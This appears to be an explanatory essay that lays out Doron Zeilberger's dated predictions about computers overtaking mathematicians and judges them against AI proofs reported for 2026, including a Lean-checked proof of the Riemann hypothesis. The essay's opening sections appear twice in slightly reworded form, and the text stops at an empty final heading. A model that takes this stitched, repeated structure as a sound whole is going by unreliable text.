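# Doron Zeilberger's predictions about computers and mathematics, judged against AI theorem proving and formal proof

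## What did Zeilberger predict, and by when?

Doron Zeilberger is an Israeli-American mathematician at Rutgers University who works in combinatorics, roughly the mathematics of counting and arranging finite collections of things. Since the early 1990s he has argued, in papers, interviews and many web essays, that computers will overtake human mathematicians and that mathematicians will stop insisting on rigorous proof. For a long time there was little to test these predictions against, but the logician Jeremy Avigad now reports in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI can prove research-level theorems, both in ordinary mathematical prose and in formal languages that a computer can check.

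Zeilberger earned his doctorate at the Weizmann Institute in Israel in 1976. Mansour (2021), in *Interview with Doron Zeilberger*, credits him with the first proof of the alternating sign matrix conjecture, a formula for counting certain square grids of 0s, 1s and −1s. The referee kept finding gaps in that proof, and Zeilberger, who wants his colleagues to relax about rigor, filled them with the help of almost 90 human checkers and a package of computer code.

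His best-known work with computers concerns identities, statements that one expression always equals another. Take a row of Pascal's triangle such as 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, cube the entries, and add them with alternating signs: 1 − 64 + 216 − 64 + 1 = 90, which is 6! divided by (2!)³. Dixon's identity gives the corresponding formula for every even-numbered row. People used to prove such identities one at a time, by ingenuity. In 1990 a journal published a very short computer-generated proof of Dixon's identity, which Zeilberger (1993), in *Theorems for a Price*, called one line long. In *Doron Zeilberger's Response to the Award of the 1998 Steele Prize* (1998), he recalled how a phone call from Herbert Wilf on December 24, 1988 turned one-line proofs of this kind into a theory. The result was the WZ method, which lets a computer prove identities about sums and supply a short certificate for each.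 Wilf and Zeilberger won the American Mathematical Society's Steele Prize for the method, which Penn's Mathematics Department, in *Herb Wilf wins 1998 AMS Steele Prize* (1998), described as a new way of finding computer-assisted proofs of formulas of the form A = B.

The Dixon paper is credited to "Shalosh B. Ekhad", Zeilberger's computer. The name is Hebrew for "three B one", after the AT&T 3B1, the first computer to have the name, which was later passed on to its successors. Zeilberger told Quanta Magazine, for *In Computers We Trust?* (2013), that he had listed Ekhad as a co-author since the late 1980s to give computers the credit they were due.

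Zeilberger publishes most of his views on his own website, in a numbered series called *Opinions of Doron Zeilberger*, which reached number 196 in June 2026. The series covers peer review, tenure and blackboard talks as well as the future of mathematics, and in most years he publishes a spoof on April 1. One spoof called on the British government to declassify Turing's supposed counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. None of the forecasts below comes from an April 1 piece, but he is a showman in his other opinions too, so their tone needs some care.

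Computer algebra software, such as Maple, manipulates formulas exactly. It is a symbolic method, meaning that the computer follows explicit rules that people wrote. In a neural method, a program learns its behavior from data or practice by adjusting numerical weights. A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and often trained further to reason through problems. A proof assistant checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language; Lean is the one that recent AI mathematics uses most. Avigad treats these technologies as distinct but stresses that they overlap and that many current systems combine them.

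### The forecasts and their dates

The earliest dated prediction is in *Theorems for a Price*. Zeilberger listed ten identities, starting with 2 + 2 = 4 and ending with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. He declared the first eight trivial and thought the other two would "quite likely" count as trivial in two hundred years. Three decades before, humans had already proved one of those two, the index theorem, which deeply links analysis and topology, so by "trivial" he meant something closer to routine than to proved, a thing a computer can do on request.

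In the same essay he imagined the abstract of a paper from about 2100. According to the abstract, the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true with probability above 0.99999, and settling it completely would cost $10 billion. Zeilberger called such a statement a priced theorem.

He then presented his predictions as fiction in *Plane Geometry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger 1998), a school textbook "downloaded" from around 2050 and offered as a sample of how mathematics would look in fifty years "and perhaps much sooner". In the foreword to a later web edition, *Introduction to Shalosh B. Ekhad XIV's Geometry Textbook (ca. 2050)*, the children of 2050 learn that the 2022 International Congress of Mathematicians made Maple the official language of mathematics, and that any PC can now prove their grandparents' theorems, and most of their conjectures, in nanoseconds.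 The congress decision is a fictional detail that should not be judged as a prediction, but the rest is close to what he was soon writing in earnest. In March 1999 he told mathematicians that their real work was to teach computers what they knew, by writing it in Maple or a similar language, and that after roughly fifty years of this work computers would not need them.

In 2009, Zeilberger made predictions over three different time horizons within six months. In January, in *Opinion 94*, he saw a reasonable chance of proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and Goldbach's conjecture "in our lifetime", but only if mathematicians settled for the usual level of rigor or less. In March, in *Opinion 97*, he predicted that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would become "utterly trivial" in at most fifty years, and he expected humans to keep writing the programs during that time. In June, in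 *Opinion 100*, he believed that computers would completely surpass humans in mathematics in two hundred years.

The nearest date Zeilberger gave in numbers comes from the 2013 interview with the journalist Natalie Wolchover. He told Quanta Magazine that most of what human mathematicians do would be "done easily by computers in 20 or 30 years".

After that he settled on fifty years. In *Opinion 141* (2015) he predicted that rigorous proof would last at most fifty more years. In *Opinion 149* (2016), written just after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, he said that mathematics would stop needing humans in fifty years, "but perhaps much sooner". He repeated that figure in *What is Mathematics and What Should it Be?* (2017), in the conversation with Mansour, in *Opinion 180* (2021), in *Opinion 182* (2022), and in the title of *Opinion 189* (2024). He did not drop it until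 *Opinion 196* (2026), where he wrote "very soon" instead.

| Year | Where | Claim | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | *Theorems for a Price* | The Riemann hypothesis is "quite likely" trivial | 2193 |
| 1993 | *Theorems for a Price* | A paper gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability and a price | about 2100 |
| 1999 | Essay of March 1999 | Computers no longer need mathematicians | about 2049 |
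| 2009 | *Opinion 97* | Wiles's proof of Fermat is utterly trivial | by 2059 |
| 2009 | *Opinion 97* | Humans still write the programs | until 2059 |
| 2009 | *Opinion 100* | Computers completely surpass humans in mathematics | by 2209 |
| 2013 | Quanta Magazine | Computers easily do most of what human mathematicians do | 2033 to 2043 |
| 2015 | *Opinion 141* | Mathematicians can safely abandon fully rigorous proof | by 2065 |
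| 2016 | *Opinion 149* | Machines manage without humans | 2066, "perhaps much sooner" |
| 2017 | *What is Mathematics and What Should it Be?* | Mathematics is what machine mathematicians do | by 2067 |
| 2020 | Mansour | Computers "will not need us" | 2070 |
| 2021 | *Opinion 180* | Most current papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, are obsolete | 2071 |
| 2022 | *Opinion 182* | The case for "conceptual" pure mathematics looks laughable | 2072 or sooner |
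| 2024 | *Opinion 189* | Mathematics is so different that today's debates about proof are of historical interest only | 2074 |
| 2024 | *Opinion 189* | What people now call mathematics has a derogatory name, like astrology | 2124 |
| 2026 | *Opinion 196* | Humans do mathematics only for fun, apart from some fifty professionals | "very soon" |

In 1999 Zeilberger predicted that computers would stop needing mathematicians in about fifty years, which implies a date around 2049. In 2020 he again gave fifty years, which moved the date to 2070. His later pieces don't explain the change. "Fifty years" was probably never a calculation, and it may have meant something like "within the careers of today's students".

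The dates also differ in kind, which affects how to judge them. "In at most fifty years" is an outer limit, so it fails only if the fifty years pass without the event. People who expected machines to overtake humans in 2015 and people who expected it in 2200 could both have agreed with the two-hundred-year statement of 2009. "Roughly fifty years" is a point estimate, which can be too early or too late. An outer limit is a weaker forecast because it rules out less, and the more distant the limit, the less credit its author deserves if the event falls within it. The sentence about humans writing the programs until 2059 sets a floor, so it would count against the prediction if humans stopped writing them sooner.

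The fifty-year and two-hundred-year statements do not necessarily conflict. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1.5% chance each year that computers will overtake humans, given that they have not yet done so. The chance that it happens within two hundred years is 1 − 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 95%, and the chance passes one half in year 46. That person could consistently say "two hundred years" when asked for near certainty and "fifty" when asked for a best guess. Zeilberger gave no probabilities for his dates, so this is only one way to reconcile them, though a fairly natural one.

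### How firmly he meant them

Zeilberger took back some of his prediction almost immediately. The *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* rejected the March 1999 essay, so he circulated it by email, and a student posted it to an internet newsgroup. Six weeks later he answered the replies, writing that proving theorems and programming computers to prove them were equally worthwhile. He said all mathematics might well be automated one day, but that he had included that prediction for dramatic effect, to spur the 99 percent of working mathematicians who, by his estimate, could not program in any serious way. His real subject, he wrote, was how to do research in the short run.

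The retraction covers the 1999 row, and I would not extend it much further, because he repeated the claim in 2009, 2016 and 2020 with no such note. In 2020 he stated it without qualification, in a journal interview about his research goals.

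## What did Zeilberger predict, and by when?

Doron Zeilberger, born in Haifa in 1950, is an Israeli-American mathematician at Rutgers University. He works in combinatorics, roughly the mathematics of counting and arranging finite collections of things. Since the early 1990s he has argued in papers, interviews and a long series of web essays that computers will overtake human mathematicians and that mathematicians will stop insisting on rigorous proof. Until recently there was little evidence to test these predictions against. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), the logician Jeremy Avigad reports that AI can now prove research-level theorems, both in ordinary mathematical prose and in formal languages that a computer can check.

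Zeilberger received his doctorate from the Weizmann Institute in Israel in 1976. Mansour (2021), in *Interview with Doron Zeilberger*, credits him with the first proof of the alternating sign matrix conjecture, a formula for counting certain square grids of 0s, 1s and −1s. Zeilberger wants his colleagues to relax about rigor, but this proof of his was checked unusually thoroughly. The referee kept finding gaps, and Zeilberger filled them with the help of almost 90 checkers and a package of computer code.

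His best-known work with computers concerns identities, which are statements that one expression always equals another. For example, cubing the entries in the row 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 of Pascal's triangle and adding them with alternating signs gives 1 − 64 + 216 − 64 + 1 = 90, which is 6! divided by (2!)³. Dixon's identity is the general rule. People used to prove such rules one at a time, by ingenuity. In *Theorems for a Price*, Zeilberger (1993) cited a one-line, computer-generated proof of Dixon's identity. In *Doron Zeilberger's Response to the Award of the 1998 Steele Prize* (1998), he recalled that a phone call from Herbert Wilf on December 24, 1988 led to a theory of such one-line proofs. The resulting WZ method lets a computer prove identities about sums and supply a short certificate for each. Wilf and Zeilberger won the American Mathematical Society's Steele Prize for this work. Penn's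 Mathematics Department, in *Herb Wilf wins 1998 AMS Steele Prize* (1998), described it as a new way of finding computer-assisted proofs of formulas of the form A = B.

The one-line proof was by "Shalosh B. Ekhad", Zeilberger's computer. The name is Hebrew for "three B one", after the first machine to have it, an AT&T 3B1, and later machines have had the same name. According to Quanta Magazine's *In Computers We Trust?* (2013), he has listed Ekhad as a co-author since the late 1980s to make the point that computers should get credit where it is due.

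Zeilberger publishes many of his views on his own website, in a numbered series called *Opinions of Doron Zeilberger*, which reached number 196 in June 2026. The series covers peer review, tenure and blackboard talks as well as the future of mathematics. Most years it includes an April 1 spoof, such as one calling on the British government to declassify Turing's supposed counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. None of the forecasts below comes from an April 1 piece, but Zeilberger writes for effect in the other pieces too, so their tone needs some care.

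Computer algebra software, such as Maple, manipulates formulas exactly by programmed rules. It is a symbolic method, meaning that the computer follows explicit rules that people wrote. In a neural method, a program learns its behavior from data or practice by adjusting numerical weights. A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and often trained further to reason through problems. A proof assistant is a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. Recent AI mathematics uses the proof assistant Lean most often. Avigad treats proof assistants, symbolic AI and neural networks as distinct technologies but stresses that they overlap and that many current systems combine them.

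### The forecasts and their dates

The earliest dated prediction is in *Theorems for a Price*. Zeilberger listed ten identities, starting with 2 + 2 = 4 and ending with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. He called the first eight trivial and thought the other two, the index theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, would "quite likely" count as trivial in two hundred years. Humans had already proved the index theorem, which links analysis and topology, three decades earlier. So by "trivial" he meant something closer to routine for a computer to do on request than simply proved.

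In the same essay, he imagined the abstract of a paper from about 2100. According to the abstract, the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true with probability above 0.99999, and settling it completely would take a budget of $10 billion. Zeilberger called such a statement a priced theorem.

*Plane Geometry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 1998) is a fictional school textbook "downloaded" from around 2050, offered as a glimpse of how mathematics would look in fifty years "and perhaps much sooner". In the foreword to a later web edition, *Introduction to Shalosh B. Ekhad XIV's Geometry Textbook (ca. 2050)*, the children of 2050 learn that the 2022 International Congress of Mathematicians chose Maple as the official language of mathematics, and that any PC can now prove their grandparents' theorems, and most of their conjectures, in nanoseconds. It would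 be unfair to count the congress as a prediction, but the rest is close to what Zeilberger was writing in earnest. In March 1999 he told mathematicians that their real work was to teach computers what they knew by writing it out in Maple or a similar language. He said this work would last for roughly fifty years, after which computers would not need them.

Between January and June 2009, Zeilberger gave three different time horizons. In January, in *Opinion 94* (2009), he saw a reasonable chance of proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and Goldbach's conjecture "in our lifetime", but only if mathematicians settled for their usual level of rigor or less. In March, in *Opinion 97* (2009), he predicted that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would become "utterly trivial" within fifty years, and expected humans to keep writing the programs during that time. In June, in *Opinion 100* (2009),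 he believed that computers would completely surpass humans in mathematics in two hundred years.

Zeilberger's nearest numerical deadline comes from his 2013 interview with the journalist Natalie Wolchover for Quanta Magazine, in which he said that most of what humans do would be "done easily by computers in 20 or 30 years".

After that he settled on fifty years. In *Opinion 141* (2015) he gave rigorous proof at most fifty more years. In *Opinion 149* (2016), written just after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, he granted that mathematics would need humans for the next fifty years, then added "but perhaps much sooner". The same figure appears in *What is Mathematics and What Should it Be?* (2017), in the conversation with Mansour, in *Opinion 180* (2021), in *Opinion 182* (2022), and in the title of *Opinion 189* (2024). In *Opinion 196* (2026) he replaced the number with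 "very soon".

| Year | Where | Claim | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | *Theorems for a Price* | The Riemann hypothesis is "quite likely" trivial | 2193 |
| 1993 | *Theorems for a Price* | A paper gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability and a price | about 2100 |
| 1999 | Essay of March 1999 | Computers no longer need mathematicians | about 2049 |
| 2009 | *Opinion 97* | Wiles's proof of Fermat is utterly trivial | by 2059 |
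| 2009 | *Opinion 97* | Humans still write the programs | until 2059 |
| 2009 | *Opinion 100* | Computers completely surpass humans in mathematics | by 2209 |
| 2013 | Quanta Magazine | Computers easily do most of what humans do in mathematics | 2033 to 2043 |
| 2015 | *Opinion 141* | Mathematicians can safely abandon fully rigorous proof | by 2065 |
| 2016 | *Opinion 149* | Machines manage without humans | 2066, "perhaps much sooner" |
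| 2017 | *What is Mathematics and What Should it Be?* | Mathematics is what machine mathematicians do | by 2067 |
| 2020 | Mansour | Computers "will not need us" | 2070 |
| 2021 | *Opinion 180* | Most current papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, are obsolete | 2071 |
| 2022 | *Opinion 182* | The case for "conceptual" pure mathematics looks laughable | 2072 or sooner |
| 2024 | *Opinion 189* | Mathematics is so different that today's debates about proof are of historical interest only | 2074 |
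| 2024 | *Opinion 189* | What people now call mathematics has a derogatory name, akin to astrology | 2124 |
| 2026 | *Opinion 196* | Humans do mathematics only for fun, apart from some fifty professionals | "very soon" |

Zeilberger's 1999 prediction implied that computers would stop needing mathematicians around 2049. His 2020 prediction implied 2070, so the event was still fifty years away. "Fifty years" probably meant something like "within the careers of today's students" rather than a calculated date. "Very soon" is not clearly any sooner, since in 2017 he wrote "very soon (in ≤ 50 years)". *WZ Theory, Chapter II*, from the late 1990s, already imagines computers doing all the serious mathematics while humans pursue it as a competitive sport with rich celebrities.

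The dates also differ in kind, which affects how to judge them. "In at most fifty years" is an outer limit, so it fails only if the event hasn't happened by the end of the period. Someone who expected machines to overtake humans in 2015 and someone who expected it in 2200 could both have signed the two-hundred-year statement of 2009. "Roughly fifty years" is a point estimate, which can be wrong because the event comes too early or too late. An outer limit is the weaker forecast because it rules out less, and the more distant the limit, the less credit its author earns for being right. The sentence about humans writing the programs until 2059 gives an earliest date, so it would count against him if machines took over the programming sooner.

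The fifty-year and two-hundred-year statements do not necessarily conflict. Suppose someone thinks that computers, if they have not already overtaken humans, have a 1.5% chance of doing so in any given year. The chance that it happens within two hundred years is then 1 − 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 95%, and the cumulative chance passes 50% in year 46. That person could say "fifty years" when asked for a best guess and "two hundred" when asked for near certainty. Zeilberger gave no probabilities for his dates, so this is only one way of reconciling them.

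### How firmly he meant them

Zeilberger soon took back part of his prediction. After the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* rejected his March 1999 essay, he circulated it by email, and six weeks later he answered the replies. He now wrote that proving theorems and programming computers to prove them were equally worthwhile. Computers might well automate all of mathematics one day, he said, but he had included that part of the prophecy for dramatic effect, because 99 percent of working mathematicians could not program in any serious way and he wanted to spur them to act. He said his real subject was how to do research in the short run.

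The retraction applies to the 1999 row of the table and probably to little else. Zeilberger made the claim again in 2016 and 2020 without such a note, and in 2020 he stated it flatly in an interview about his research goals.

Zeilberger hedged more carefully in *Opinion 100*. He called arguments by the physicist Roger Penrose and the computer scientist Avi Wigderson flawed, reading them as attempts to show that human mathematicians will always have an edge over computers. But he added that he had no proof of the opposite and that the question was still open. He also limited himself to mathematics, allowing that humans might always be better at gossip.

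When Mansour asked what mathematics he would like to see in the next ten to twenty years, Zeilberger named computer-generated or computer-assisted proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, of P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems whose answers are easy to check are hard to solve) and of the Collatz conjecture, a puzzle about a simple rule for whole numbers. These were hopes rather than predictions, so they are not in the table. After the philosopher Silvia De Toffoli published a rebuttal in 2024, he added a note to *Opinion 189* agreeing with her about the near future of proof and placing his own vision in "the day after tomorrow", a phrase he had used as a heading in 1993.

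### Four claims, and what would count for each

Zeilberger tends to make four predictions together, about computers' mathematical ability, the timing, the method and the fate of proof, but some could be right and others wrong. For example, a machine could outdo every human mathematician using a method he dislikes, on a date he did not expect, and still produce complete rigorous proofs.

Zeilberger's claim about ability is that computers will eventually do anything a human can do in mathematics, much better and faster. The claim gains support if computers prove theorems in many fields that strong mathematicians have tried and failed to prove, and supply the ideas themselves. That last condition comes from Zeilberger, who noted in *Opinion 149* that the computer proofs of the four color theorem and the Kepler conjecture had rested on human ideas, and did not count them as machines managing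 on their own. The claim would lose support if people kept succeeding in some area of mathematics where computers fail. It might also lose support if computers lag behind people in work other than proving. The mathematician Minhyong Kim told Quanta Magazine that many of his colleagues care more about building theories than about the resulting proofs. A computer that only proves what people ask it to prove has not surpassed them at building theories.

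Judging the timing means comparing events with the table and noting whether each prediction is an upper limit, an estimate or a minimum. If machines overtake humans in the 2020s, the two-hundred-year statement will be true but deserve little credit, while "roughly fifty years" from 1999 will be too late by a couple of decades, an error that favors his general outlook because machines will have advanced faster than he predicted.

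Zeilberger expected people to teach computers mathematics by programming it. In 1999 that meant transcribing the human mathematical heritage into Maple. In *Opinion 100* it meant teaching computers the tricks that mathematicians use, and in *Opinion 184* (2022) he named computer algebra systems, "rather than Coq and Lean" (Coq is another proof assistant), as the natural heirs of the algorithmic tradition he admires. Breakthroughs from programs whose rules mathematicians wrote would therefore support his prediction, but breakthroughs from neural networks that learned their skill from data, or from systems built around a proof assistant, would not. If a system mixes the two kinds of method, the judgment depends on which part did what people could not.

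Zeilberger predicts that mathematicians will first accept semi-rigorous proofs, his term for evidence that makes a statement almost certain without a complete proof, and later do without rigor altogether. Journals that print priced theorems, and mathematicians who build on them, would support this prediction. It would be undermined if mathematicians kept demanding full proofs, or demanded stricter ones because machines had made them easy to produce.

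No proof could refute this last claim on Zeilberger's terms, because he holds in *Opinion 189* and *Opinion 196* that any statement a human or a machine can fully prove is trivial for that very reason. Even a rigorous proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not show that deep mathematics still has room for rigor, since by his definition the proof would make the theorem trivial. The claim can only be tested by looking at what mathematicians publish, trust and rely on, whether or not he would call it trivial.

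## Can machines now prove what he said they would, and did it happen on his schedule?

Computers can now prove theorems that strong mathematicians tried and failed to prove for decades, and nearly all the evidence for this dates from 2026. In 2024, AI's best-known mathematical results came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for schoolchildren. Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal level that year, work that *Nature* published in November 2025, according to the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. In 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level.

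AI next began contributing to research mathematics, slowly at first. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles said AI "really started being useful" in 2025. No single result was yet a "world-beating breakthrough". Castelvecchi wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (May 2026) that the systems still mostly rehashed techniques from the literature.

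That same month an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had stood for 80 years. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the maximum grows barely faster than n, but the model showed that some arrangements have more pairs than his conjecture allows. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that most mathematicians had expected Erdős to be right.

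July brought a result that a patient reader can check by hand. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move every point of a space to a new position by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches volume near each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the conjecture said, then no two points can land in the same place. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5 during the football World Cup final. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces his post. Writing u for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to

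(u³z + y²u(3u + 1), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) both land on (0, 2, 0).

On October 6 OpenAI released 377 results at once. Pagel writes that just under half came with Lean proofs, and that few people, if any, fully understand them. Pagel also writes that on November 24 the company released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, a value in question since 1969. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, while under the theorem the best possible method takes about n^2.25.

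Pagel used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count, with Claude's help, how many famous problems were solved each year. She found about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. The list is a rough measure, and three of the 13 were not yet on it, but the jump is too large to be explained by how she counted.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Zeilberger kept returning to this problem, and as late as August 2026 it still seemed out of reach for AI. Anthropic announced that month that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis, though it had improved a known result on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Another August essay, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), called AI models "nowhere near as capable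 as experienced academic mathematicians".

By mid-October AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It confines the zeros to a narrower band than mathematicians had been able to establish, but not to a single line, as the full hypothesis does. Human experts had already worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

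On November 20 Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes him as a number theorist and a junior fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports that he used an internal Anthropic model. The note's timeline starts with an argument that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends on November 16.

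The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for an easier, related problem about curves over finite number systems. To bound the number of points on such a curve, Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes many times at each point. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes at least m times at each point, there are at most d/m points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive substitute, a chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another. Each lift imitates one more repetition. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts.

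On a first look, Tao thought the proof used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large body of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory to symmetry. Five months earlier, in *Opinion 196*, Zeilberger had cited the program as an example of the baroque mathematics that people built because they lacked computers. He admitted that he did not understand it and found it boring.

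Alpöge released only a Lean archive and no paper, because the prose version he drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages. The archive holds 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines of code, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. The five main theorems are the Riemann hypothesis and four versions of its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study primes in evenly spaced sequences, as the zeta function is used to study primes in general.

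A formal proof of a theorem is useful only if its formal statement expresses that theorem correctly, and Alpöge could use a statement that others had written. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged a complete, error-free compilation on the day of release. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities jointly declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles and proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

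On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed every check. Explaining the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems, but the guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formalization at Imperial College London, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

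Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, once joked that he would not want to meet an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis. After compiling the archive, he called the proof "a human triumph, and a day for celebration", according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that anything so unintelligible should not be called a proof. Their objection concerns the purpose of proof and gives no reason to doubt that the theorem is true.

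On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that aimed to prove the generalized hypothesis. Within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 035*.

### Navier–Stokes, and the problems still open

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in finite time. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution on September 8. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts the dispute over credit that followed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same family of equations. They had shown that several fluid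 equations break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and they released their results early because of what Tao (2026) called "external events".

Torres reports that in October Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one, so checking the Lean proof could not verify the written argument. On November 20 Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, published a proof of a stronger result, that a flow can break down with no outside force. Tao describes the strategy as an expected one, in which they compute an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then prove rigorously that an exact solution lies nearby. He considers the paper readable but in need of a proper write-up. The answer to the Millennium question is therefore that smooth flows can break down, and Lean has checked the proof.

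P versus NP, another of Zeilberger's favorite problems, was still open on November 25. That day, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that a prediction market gave it a better than even chance of being resolved before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier. Mowshowitz thought the market had overreacted. In October, OpenAI had published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain puzzles take exponentially long to solve. The hypothesis would have implied P ≠ NP, the answer Zeilberger hoped a computer would prove, so the disproof rules out one way of reaching that answer but leaves the question open.

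The 2026 solutions that Pagel names do not include Goldbach's conjecture or the 3x + 1 problem (the Collatz conjecture). The generalized Riemann hypothesis implies that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, which Harald Helfgott had already proved in 2013, but mathematicians know of no way to get from that result to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

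### What the people did

Alpöge spent months steering Claude through repeated attempts. By his account, quoted by Mowshowitz, he saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the real problem it resembled, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Most of OpenAI's October results took much less human guidance. They came from a single prompt of a few sentences, according to Quanta's reporting, which Torres summarizes.

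Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, describes her experience with prompts of a few sentences. Leslie Ann Goldberg works at Oxford on the border of combinatorics, probability and theoretical computer science, not far from Zeilberger's field. Her sample prompt names the problem, suggests work to build on, urges the model to keep trying, and asks for a Lean certificate and the source of a finished paper. She reports that models given prompts like this have solved real problems, including some that she had tried and failed to solve. She writes, "I did not predict this development", and says she did not believe it until she saw it at the end of July 2026.

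She also predicts that AI solutions will dominate mathematics for about 20 years, after which the world will need people to supply the key ideas, and she doubts that AI will ever be able to supply them. She dated that judgment September 23, and two months later Alpöge credited Claude with the central idea of the Riemann proof. That is the kind of contribution she doubted AI could make, though one case does not refute her, particularly since Alpöge supplied the starting point.

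People still chose most of the targets. Alpöge tried the Jacobian conjecture because Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago asked about it. People also vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, organized the checks and began writing explanations. But Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Before their September release, Alpöge and Buckmaster spent weeks reworking AI-generated arguments into acceptable form, and Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao by phone.

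Zeilberger was right about computers' ability to prove theorems. The Riemann proof even largely meets his own condition that the machine supply the ideas. His full claim, that computers will do anything a human mathematician can, goes further than the evidence. The 2026 results mostly answer questions people had already asked, and do not show a machine deciding which new theory is worth building.

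### Only for fun?

Zeilberger's latest forecast is that humans will soon do mathematics only for fun, apart from about fifty "grandmasters" who compete in tournaments. Others now make similar comparisons. Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes episode "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", referring to the computer's 1997 defeat of the world chess champion. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, likened the Riemann proof to Move 37, AlphaGo's surprise move against Lee Sedol.

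Goldberg worries most about young mathematicians. She points out that departments judge them by the open problems they solve, and that a new model may do in minutes what takes a student four years. She thinks it has become very difficult, and probably impossible, to find suitable problems for PhD students. She also says many young people are already leaving the field, but gives no numbers.

That fear is about careers. It could come true without a machine taking anyone's job, because students could leave mathematics, or never start, while tenured professors carry on.

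Some established mathematicians have responded to AI by working with it. Sutherland and Rubinstein used it to check the Riemann proof, and Rubinstein is using it to draft his guide. Both men were doing professional work that arose from the AI proof, but two examples cannot show how the whole profession is changing. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) found his colleagues' responses generally positive in tone, though all of them expected their daily work to change.

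### The dates

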